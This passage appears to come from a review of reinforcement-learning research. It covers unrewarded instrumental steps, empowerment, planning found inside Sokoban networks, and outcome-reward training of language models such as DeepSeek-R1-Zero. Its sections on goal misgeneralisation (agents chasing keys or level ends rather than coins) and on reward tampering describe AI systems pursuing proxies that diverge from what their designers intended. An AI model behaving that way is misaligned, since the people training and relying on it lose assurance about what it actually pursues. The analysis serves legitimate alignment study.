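Other experiments changed the vectors directly to see whether the agent's behaviour would change too. In a maze with four rooms, the researchers gave one patch of floor the same vector as the goal. The agent visited the patch much more often, and frequently made a detour there even after it had learned to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's vector, the agent avoided that room and found another way round. They also moved the agent's starting point close to the goal partway through training. The agent headed for the nearest region whose vectors closely resembled the goal's, even when there was a shorter path to the goal. These interventions are the best evidence for the explanation, because they show that resemblance guides the agent rather than merely correlating with its progress.

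### What low-rank representations contribute

The simplified version explored well without a neural network, so the network can't be the main cause of the exploration. Bastankhah and colleagues attribute it to *low-rank representations*, meaning that the algorithm represents each state with a short vector and computes the similarity between any two states from their vectors.

With five disks, the Tower of Hanoi has 243 states. Storing a separate resemblance for every pair of states would take 59,049 numbers. The simplified algorithm stores 16 numbers per state, or 3,888 in total, and calculates the resemblances from them. It can't adjust one resemblance without affecting others, so what it learns about one state changes how it treats many others.

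When the researchers replaced the vectors with a full table and kept the same training rule, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that single-goal exploration with neural networks stopped working well when they replaced the critic's two separate vectors with a single network that took the state, action and goal together.

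Neural networks still help in large environments. Once the critic has ruled out one place, a network tends to lower the resemblance of neighbouring places too, so the agent doesn't have to visit each of them. Without this, the agent might have to search every state in the worst case.

Where the agent chooses to go also matters. In the four-room maze, a version that pursued a new random goal in every episode reduced the resemblance of the visited rooms unevenly and often got stuck in small areas where the resemblance was still slightly higher. The single-goal agent kept moving to wherever the resemblance was highest, which is also where training could reduce it most.

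The two studies got different results when the goal didn't exist. In the simplified maze, an agent with an imaginary goal eventually covered every room and then wandered at random, since no state resembled the goal any longer. Liu and colleagues' network-based agent got stuck trying to reach an impossible position in its maze and left many states unexplored. The simplified result shows that exploration doesn't require a real goal, but evidently this doesn't hold for every version of the method.

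### Goals compared with novelty bonuses

Bastankhah and colleagues also compared the single-goal method with PPO plus random network distillation. This time the novelty-seeking agent also received a reward for reaching the goal. The table gives the share of available states each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

| Maze | Single goal | Novelty bonus plus goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four rooms | 90% | 82% |
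| One room with a randomly changing number | 36% | 91% |
| An extra direction of movement that is never useful | 40% | 65% |

The second maze is a version of the "noisy TV" problem. In one room, part of the agent's observation changed randomly at every step, so each moment there looked new. The novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as the single-goal agent, even after it had found the goal.

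The distraction hurt the novelty-seeking agent's performance less than you might expect from these numbers. In the ordinary maze, the single-goal agent reached the goal 98% of the time and the novelty-seeking agent 90%. The noisy room reduced these rates by about 8% and 11%, respectively. The novelty bonus wasted exploration but didn't stop the agent from solving the task. The gap could be wider in longer tasks with more distractions, which the small maze didn't test.

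### One goal for several agents

Nimonkar and colleagues used a multi-agent version of this method to train StarCraft agents to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. Each agent chose its own actions from what it could see, but the critic learned to predict the result for the whole team. In a battle with five units on each side, the team reached a 95% win rate. MASER, a method that looks for useful subgoals in past experience, reached 1% when rewarded only for winning.

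Nimonkar and colleagues tried adding three ordinary kinds of exploration to a standard algorithm: random noise in the actions, random noise in the network's weights, and a bonus for varied behaviour. None of them produced a win in that battle. However, the standard algorithms won some battles when the units and starting positions varied at random. With five units per side, one of these algorithms did better on average than the goal-reaching team. The researchers suspect that the variation made the agents explore more, so some of the goal-reaching method's advantage may be specific to battles that always start the same way.

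Writing down a goal state can also be hard. The team's goal was a property of the battle that many different final positions satisfy. The method still worked, and did slightly better, when the researchers gave it one complete example of a won battle, including irrelevant details such as where the units stood.

### Empowerment

Empowerment requires neither a reward nor an example of the result. It measures how much an agent's choices can influence its future situations. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, define the empowerment of a state $s_0$ as

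$$\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s_0)$$

*Z* is a skill chosen at random from a set, and $S_+$ is a state the agent later reaches by following it. *I* is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much information the later state gives about the skill. The maximum is over all sets of skills the agent could have.

In the simplest case, each skill leads reliably to its own distinct result, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results. For example, if a player with no materials can produce only two different inventories, its empowerment is 1 bit, rising to 4 bits if it can produce sixteen at a crafting table with wood and stone. A dead player has an empowerment of zero. An agent that maximises empowerment should therefore survive and collect materials, even without a reward for either.

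Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in a large game, so the algorithm estimates it with two policies. In Crafter, the first policy acts for 100 steps and is trained to reach a state with high empowerment. The second then follows a randomly chosen skill for up to 900 steps. A classifier predicts the skill from the state where it began and a later state. The second policy receives reward when the classifier can easily tell its skills apart, and the first receives reward for reaching states where the second's expected reward is high.

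After a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode. According to Ji and colleagues, the best earlier agents without game rewards had unlocked about 5.5 with the same amount of training. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

The designers did guide the agent somewhat, however, by defining empowerment over the inventory alone. They left out health because an agent trained to control it precisely might learn skills for losing it. The inventory has twelve entries, six for materials and six for tools. Twelve of the achievements consist of obtaining one of these items, and another four consist of placing something, which uses up materials. The measure doesn't include achievements, but it directs the agent toward the inventory changes that most of them involve. This choice may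 account for part of the lead over earlier methods.

In a simpler environment, Ji and colleagues showed that a robot's behaviour depends on which variables empowerment covers. They put a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered the robot's whole state, the robot walked to the centre, from where it could go in any direction. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the robot walked to the ball and kicked it in different directions.

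The number of achievements is also an imperfect measure of empowerment. The researchers tested a variant without a correction that keeps the estimate from being too high. It unlocked more than nine achievements, although its estimates were no longer a lower bound on empowerment.

The paper's most striking behaviour is house-building. Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables while defending itself against enemies. Stills from the other four training runs show other structures in selected episodes. As with Hafner's closed caves, we don't know how often agents built these structures.

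It is also unclear why the agent built the house. A wall could increase its empowerment by keeping it alive. But placing a table also uses up wood, and this change in the inventory may help the classifier recognise a skill, so the house could be partly a by-product of spending materials. Comparing the estimated empowerment with and without the walls, at night and with the same inventory, would help distinguish the two explanations.

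### Compulsory steps without a reward

By contrast, agents kept failing in a study of what Molinghen and Lenaerts call zero-incentive dynamics, the required stages that bring no extra reward.

The main test is a cooperative puzzle on a grid. Four agents must get past three laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can safely stand in a beam of its own colour and block it so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The agents earn one point for collecting a gem or reaching an exit. If an agent dies, they lose one point and the episode ends. They get nothing for blocking a beam or crossing its path.

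Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five methods on this puzzle for four million steps, with 16 runs each, and none learned to complete it. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are general methods for teams of agents. The other two, MASER and HAVEN, were designed to use subgoals, but they did no better than VDN. The researchers suspect that both need some reward at a subgoal before they can identify it. When the agents also received a reward the first time they crossed each laser, all five methods learned to complete the puzzle.

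The added reward could have helped by reinforcing crossings the agents had found by chance, and by making credit assignment easier because it came sooner after the crossing. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. The agents also had little time to explore at random, since the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% within the first 50,000 steps, or about 1% of the training. More exploration might have helped, but the agents would still have been unlikely to find a long coordinated sequence.

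A second experiment varied the timing of the reward. On a smaller map with two lasers, the researchers trained VDN and rewarded each crossing either immediately or after a delay of one to four steps. The agents received the same number of rewards in every version, but the sooner the reward followed the crossing, the better the policy they learned. A designer who adds an intermediate reward should therefore give it as soon after the useful step as possible.

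Ideally, the agents would find the bottlenecks themselves. Molinghen and Lenaerts tried an older method that draws a network of the states visited so far and looks for narrow connections between its parts. It worked well with one agent on a simple map, less well with two, and not at all with three. Its computing time grew exponentially with the number of agents. They conclude that no existing method can deal with zero-incentive dynamics. That claim is broader than their evidence supports, because it rests on five methods on one difficult map. They didn't test novelty bonuses, empowerment or single-goal learning on the puzzle.

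Liu, Bastankhah, Nimonkar and their colleagues didn't test single-goal learning on the laser puzzle either. Their tests do include required steps that earn no reward, since a robot arm has to reach a block before it can move it. And MASER, which failed with the lasers, also failed in the StarCraft battle that agents using single-goal learning learned to win. This makes single-goal learning a reasonable candidate for the puzzle, but only a candidate, because the lasers require one agent to stand still for another's benefit, and a single wrong step ends the episode for everyone. A direct test would give the agents the exit positions as their goal and train them for the same four million steps.

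## Has the agent learned a plan, a habit or a new goal?

There are several possible explanations for why Hafner's agent closed its cave at night. It might have predicted that zombies would come and that a wall would stop them. It might have placed stones whenever the image went dark near a cave mouth, because doing so had led to reward in the past. Or it might have treated a closed cave as a goal in itself. In training, all three would produce much the same behaviour and return.

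### Telling the three apart

An agent *plans* if it represents possible future steps and chooses among them by their likely consequences. It acts from *habit* if a familiar situation directly triggers an action that was rewarded in the past. It has acquired a *new goal* if it competently pursues an instrumental step even where that step no longer raises the return.

One way to separate them is to change the game after training.

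| Change to the game | Planner aiming at the return | Habit | New goal of closing caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monsters appear at night | Stops building, if it can tell | Keeps building | Keeps building |
| No stone is left, but a table would fill the gap | Uses the table | Leaves the gap open | Uses the table |

Neither change is enough by itself, because the first doesn't distinguish a habit from a new goal and the second doesn't distinguish a new goal from a plan. An agent can also have both a plan and a new goal, if it plans how to reach something the designer never wanted.

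Even good behavioural tests can mislead, because an agent with enough habits may happen to handle the new situation without planning. The best evidence about planning therefore comes from inside the network.

### A plan drawn on the board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game from reward in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, earned 10 for finishing and lost 0.01 per step. This reward is not sparse, because the agent earns points for each box it places, but it earns none for walking round to the far side of a box or moving one box out of another's way.

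The agent is *model-free*, meaning that, unlike the Dreamer agents, it has no component built to predict what will happen next in the game. It uses a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers of memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer, and it updates all three layers three times before every move. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of puzzles it hadn't seen.

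Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They looked for plans with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For every square, one probe predicted which side the agent would next enter it from, if ever, and another predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The correct answers depended on what the agent did later, so the researchers knew them only after the episode ended.

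The box probe worked well even when given only the 32 numbers for the square in question. In the second layer, its F1 scores for the four directions were between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts. A probe given the raw contents of the same square scored at most 0.31, and adding the eight neighbouring squares raised this only to about 0.4.

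Together, the predicted directions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent doesn't appear to store a list of moves. When Bush and colleagues used probes to predict its action at each of the next ten steps, the probes did only a little better than probes of the raw board.

The routes also change before the agent moves. Several grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some examples the agent replaces a problematic route with a longer one. This is evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but it comes from selected examples and is weaker than the evidence that the agent has plans.

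### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. Each probe has learned a vector $w_k$ for each of its answers *k*, such as "left" or "never". Adding that vector to the memory $g_{x,y}$ for a square,

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

should make the network treat the square as if *k* were true of it.

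The researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then changed one of the agent's layers, writing "never" along the short route and a single direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route, for each layer they changed.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
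|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Same change with random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Same change with random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The agent worked out the rest of the long route itself, as one would expect if it were planning. This was fairly easy, though, because the levels had only two routes, so ruling out one left only the other.

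In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on the same kind of network, using difficult puzzles from a standard collection. Changing a planned push changed what the agent did with the box in 49% of cases. This rose to 82% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Many of the failed changes called for pushing a box somewhere it could never leave, and the agent tended not to make such pushes. Changing the agent's planned walking route had much less effect, with success rates of 7% and 21% on the same two measures. The plan seems to consist mainly of how the boxes will move.

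### Pacing up and down to gain time

Extra time before acting should help an agent that plans but not one that follows a fixed habit. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave the network 15 more updates. The routes in its memory became better predictions of what it later did.

They also designed 200 levels to penalize acting too quickly. In these levels, one box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time, but it solved the vast majority when given a few steps of standing still. Whether the same network plans around this tempting mistake therefore depends on how long it has to compute.

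On ordinary puzzles the gain is much smaller. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. They also noticed that their agent sometimes took the extra time without being made to. It would walk in a circle without touching any boxes, although it lost 0.1 points for each step.

Several results suggest that the circling served a purpose. Most circles began within the first five steps of a puzzle, when the plan was least complete. The plan improved faster while the agent was circling than at comparable moments when it wasn't. Forcing the agent to stand still for the first six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with an equally long pause, the agent's next 30 moves were unchanged in at least 60% of levels.

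They then trained new agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still, but the total time they spent either circling or standing still hardly changed. Some circles may still have been accidents, but most look like an unusual kind of instrumental step, one that loses reward immediately and gains only time to improve the plan.

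### Does the agent search among plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that their agent did not search in the strict sense of generating several plans, predicting the value of each and choosing the best. They couldn't find any number in the network that represented a plan's value.

Some of the same researchers came closer to finding a search in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They sorted the network's 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 that store routes. Erasing what those 59 had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

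The researchers could also follow how the network builds a route. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by marking the first squares of a path, and others extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the extending weights carry back along the path until it disappears. Where two paths compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained separately. In one case, they made the extending weights 1.4 times stronger, and an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 puzzle.

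This is good evidence for Bush and colleagues' second condition, since the network drops routes that wouldn't work. Whether this is search depends on whether competition between two activations counts as comparing values. I don't think the label matters much, because either way the network forms alternatives, rejects some and acts on what remains.

Du and Chung (2026) partially checked the Sokoban results in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a team of AI research agents the trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without sharing the earlier findings. The team recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues' paper. It did best at reading future moves from the network and missed that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. This is not a fully independent replication, because Chung co-wrote both papers and the language models' training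 data may have included the original.

Most of this evidence comes from one game and one family of networks, whose memory is laid out like the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override this look-ahead. A network can therefore contain both a plan and a habit, and finding a plan in the network doesn't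 prove that the move came from it.

### Foraging from memory

The survival games are harder to study this way, because the agent sees only its surroundings and has to remember the rest. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, adapted Craftax into ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 arena of which the agent sees 9 × 11 squares. Cows gather in patches that run out for a while when the agent eats from them, and predators appear near the food. At each step, the reward is

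$$R = 0.1 \times \big[1 + \mathrm{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \mathrm{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\big]$$

where the sign is +1 above five, −1 below five and 0 at exactly five. An agent with all four levels above five earns 0.5 per step. The paper describes the reward as positive only when all four are above the threshold, but by the formula an agent with two above and two below still earns 0.1. Either way, the reward is simple and frequent, and it pays nothing for exploring or for remembering where the cows are.

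The agents learned with PPO and a recurrent network, which has a running memory like an LSTM's. Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured three things.

To study exploration, the researchers traced the agents' paths and calculated how evenly each agent spread its time over the arena. Early in training, the agents mostly waited near the starting point. After about 20,000 rounds, they switched rather abruptly to longer journeys. Trained agents first walked outwards in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes.

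To test whether the agents used memory, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted which known patch an agent would return to, looking at each choice 50 steps before the agent ate. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, eaten less often and met fewer predators. A network without memory did much worse at the game. These results are good evidence that the agents used what they had seen earlier, although the statistical model shows only which features correlated with their choices.

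To test for planning, the researchers predicted the agent's past and future positions from the network's current state, and did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction. This is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban results, because an agent that follows regular routes out of habit also has predictable future positions, and nobody changed the stored positions to see whether the agent would go somewhere else.

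In these experiments, the agents were also trained to predict their own position relative to the starting point, so the position signal didn't come from the game's reward alone. Without that training, the researchers could no longer read the agents' positions better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The paper's claim that planning-like behaviour arises "purely through emergent dynamics" is therefore too strong for this part of the evidence.

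ForageWorld doesn't settle whether agents look ahead to the night. Its rules allow sleep only when energy is below half, so an agent that goes to bed when tired may have planned to sleep, or may just be responding to its energy level.

### Keys with nothing left to open

The standard example of an instrumental step that outlived its use comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, and picking up a key earned nothing. With *K* keys and *C* chests, the most chests an agent can open is

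$$\min(K, C)$$

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every additional key let the agent open one more chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward and lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

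Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new situations but appears to pursue something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. They give no figures for how often the agent did this in the keys experiment, so the experiment is best treated as a demonstration.

The agent found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, which rules out the simplest kind of habit, repeating fixed movements. But its network had no memory, and a general rule such as "move towards anything that looks like a key" would explain its behaviour towards both the useless keys and the pictures in the corner. Whether to call such a rule a goal depends partly on the definition. Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour and say that their work doesn't show an agent optimising for a goal internally.

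Their better-measured experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had learned to pursue something that only accompanied the reward, whereas keys had been a means of getting it.

### When does training remove the wrong goal?

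In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, the agent learned to go to the corner where the cheese always was, and it kept relying on the corner until the area where the cheese could appear had become quite large.

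Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why such proxies survive. Scale returns so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy costs the agent anything. A policy that perfectly pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is

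$$\text{shortfall} \le \alpha \times 1 + (1-\alpha) \times 0 = \alpha$$

Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible return. If it stops within ε of that return and α is no larger than ε, a policy with the wrong goal can be counted as a success. The theorem shows only that this can happen. What a particular network learns also depends on which features it picks up most easily.

Surplus keys are an especially mild case, because the agent still opens every chest eventually. If the detour delays the last chest by 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent loses about 39% of that chest's value. With no discounting and no time limit, it loses nothing, so training on return would never remove the detour.

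As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent's *regret* is largest, meaning the gap between its return and the best possible return on that level. For example, if the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, training shifts to levels where the cheese is elsewhere. They prove that a policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than agents trained in the ordinary way on random levels, but still did so in some cases.

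An agent can also keep a goal after its reward changes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. They then retrained most of the agents on a different object. Finally, they offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

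Giving each object a single score correctly predicted which of two objects the agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although nothing in training required consistent preferences. After the second stage, the agent was still somewhat drawn to features of the first-stage object, even when the second object didn't share them. When the two objects did share a feature, the agent learned to value that feature more and the new one less. The objects had earned reward directly, so this doesn't test instrumental steps, but it does show that what an agent pursues can depend on its whole training history and not only on its latest reward.

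### Is reward what a trained agent aims at?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that people often misdescribe what reward does. In a policy-gradient update, the reward determines how strongly training reinforces the computations that led to an action. The network doesn't need to represent reward, let alone value it, for this to happen. If an agent gets its rewards by going to chests, training reinforces whatever made it go there, but doesn't reinforce tampering with the reward counter if the agent never tries it. Turner concluded that agents trained this way will not come to value the reward signal primarily for its own sake.

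The reply is that a policy that follows the reward earns more than one that follows chests whenever the two call for different actions, so strong enough training on varied enough situations should select the policy that follows the reward. The argument is strongest for an agent that understands how its designers train it, because it could work out what will earn reward in situations it has never met. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests a connection between the two views by treating reward tampering as a form of goal misgeneralisation. On that account, the reward signal is one more thing that accompanies the intended goal throughout training and may diverge from it later.

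"Pursuing reward" can mean behaving in ways that bring a high return in the situations a policy trained on, or representing the reward signal and seeking it in new situations too. Training directly selects only for the first. The Crafter agent that walked into lava when it was hungry could be doing either. Its behaviour closely fits maximising the discounted return, but a learned rule to walk into lava when food is low would produce the same deaths.

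The experiments with new situations mostly favour Turner. The key collector and the coin runner both gave up reward to pursue something that used to go with it. In CoinRun, the agent didn't follow its own estimate of future reward. That estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level and was about the same with or without a coin there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

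The Sokoban network's internals support the same conclusion. Its reward includes a penalty for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no trace of that penalty in the strength of the stored routes. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects box and target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. They describe the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and say its goal differs slightly and harmlessly from the training reward.

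Selection still explains a good deal. Moving the coin in a few training levels was enough to make agents pursue it, and the Sokoban agents adjusted their pacing to the penalty for standing still. In both cases, training covered the situation and the wrong behaviour reduced reward. Brown and Young's agents kept their old preferences where these did not reduce reward during the second stage.

The selection argument is strongest for agents that have information about how they were trained. None of these agents had any, so the experiments don't test that case. They are still evidence against assuming that an agent aims at reward just because it was trained with reward.

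## Do language models trained on outcome rewards develop strategies of their own?

DreamerV2 had no information about zombies or stones before its first episode in Crafter. By contrast, before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already trained on an enormous amount of human text, including worked solutions, discussions of software bugs and stories of people cheating in exams. If the model checks its answers after reinforcement learning, it may have done so occasionally before, and the training may only have made checking more common.

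### Selection among a model's own answers

The policy here is the language model. Each token it writes is an action, and an episode is one complete answer or one attempt at a longer task with tools. Developers often train such models on an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final result, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

GRPO, the method that gives every token in an answer the same credit, samples a group of *G* answers to one question and compares them with each other. Answer *i*, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

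$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and a correct one earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.87 and that of each wrong answer is about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often on hard tasks. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that roughly 40% of groups contained only failures when they trained small models to work in a computer's command line.

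A strategy can therefore gain only once the model has tried it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a formula for how one update changes the probability of a particular response $\tau_i$. Without its noise terms, the formula is

$$\Delta\pi(\tau_i) \approx \eta\,\pi(\tau_i)\,f_i$$

where $\pi(\tau_i)$ is the response's current probability, $\eta$ is the step size and $f_i$ is the total push that training gives it. Biologists use equations of this kind, called replicator equations, for variants spreading through a population. With the same push, a response with a probability of 0.1 gains a thousand times as much as one with a probability of 0.0001.

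Reinforcing one response also strengthens similar ones, which can favour strategies that were common at the start. Suppose strategies A and B always succeed and C always fails, the model uses them 30%, 20% and 50% of the time, and each response reinforces only responses that use the same strategy. The average reward is 0.5, so each success earns 0.5 more than average. The push on A is therefore proportional to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the push on B to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A grows faster than B although they work equally well, and its lead widens with every update. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* discusses similar "rich-get-richer dynamics".

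An untrained policy in Crafter gives its seventeen actions roughly equal chances, so no strategy starts out much more likely than another. Before a language model is trained on outcome rewards, its training on human text has already made some strategies thousands of times more likely than others.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a *base model*, one that has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to answer questions. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked examples of reasoning before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it hypothesized that human examples might keep the model from exploring other ways to reason (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

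The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for accuracy, which a fixed rule checked by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the model's program on test cases. The other was for format, which required the model to put its reasoning between a particular pair of markers. The prompt also told the model to think before answering. The designers therefore asked for reasoning, but neither part of the reward was for making it longer or checking it.

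Over 10,400 training steps, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and it more often rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one solution the developers published, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through its algebra, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation.

The model's accuracy with a single answer on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the developers sampled several answers and took the most common one. Both later scores are well above the average human competitor's.

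Checking counts as an unrewarded step on the first two of the three questions from the start of the report, and plausibly on the third, since catching a mistake can turn a wrong answer into a right one. But the checks and the scores rose together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. A direct test would stop the trained model from checking its work and measure how far its accuracy fell.

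The growth in length was also partly due to a change the model couldn't have made itself. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they write that both length and performance jumped as a result. *DeepSeek-R1* nevertheless attributes the growth "solely" to the model's own adaptation.

R1-Zero also developed some unwanted habits. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which the reward did nothing to prevent. When the developers trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, and performance fell slightly. Mixing languages may have helped a little, or the extra reward may have competed with the one for accuracy.

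R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million answers, 512 at each step, so even rare habits had many chances to be reinforced. A habit that appeared in one in a thousand answers at the start would have appeared about 5,300 times even if training had never made it more common.

### Were the abilities there before?

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, approached this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

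$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt, but that the base models overtook them when given many. They concluded that training had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already find, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all.

An invented example with two problems shows how both results can be true at once.

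| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Trained model, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Trained model, 256 attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model succeeds on the first attempt over four times as often, but it has lost the approach that occasionally solved problem B. One would expect this if a strategy that was common at the start displaced the others.

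Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from, already produced self-checking "aha moments" before any reinforcement learning. They also found that the usual form of GRPO has a bias that makes wrong answers longer, so some of the extra length in the responses of models trained this way may not improve their answers.

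*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) compared two small models of the same size, from the Qwen and Llama families. Both were trained in the same way on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen, which already tended to verify its results and backtrack from dead ends, improved far more. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on a few examples of these habits, the same training then improved it about as much as Qwen. Even examples with wrong final answers worked, as long as they showed the habits. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the researchers changed the starting habits and kept the reward the same.

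One difficulty with judging novelty by what a base model can do in many attempts is that the model may guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, so guessing doesn't explain the whole result, though it may inflate the scores.

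The criterion is also too easy to meet, because a neural network gives almost every possible sequence some probability above zero. By this standard, an untrained Crafter policy could already build a shelter, since it would eventually close a cave by accident, but nobody would call that an ability. The strategy's initial probability therefore matters more than whether it was possible.

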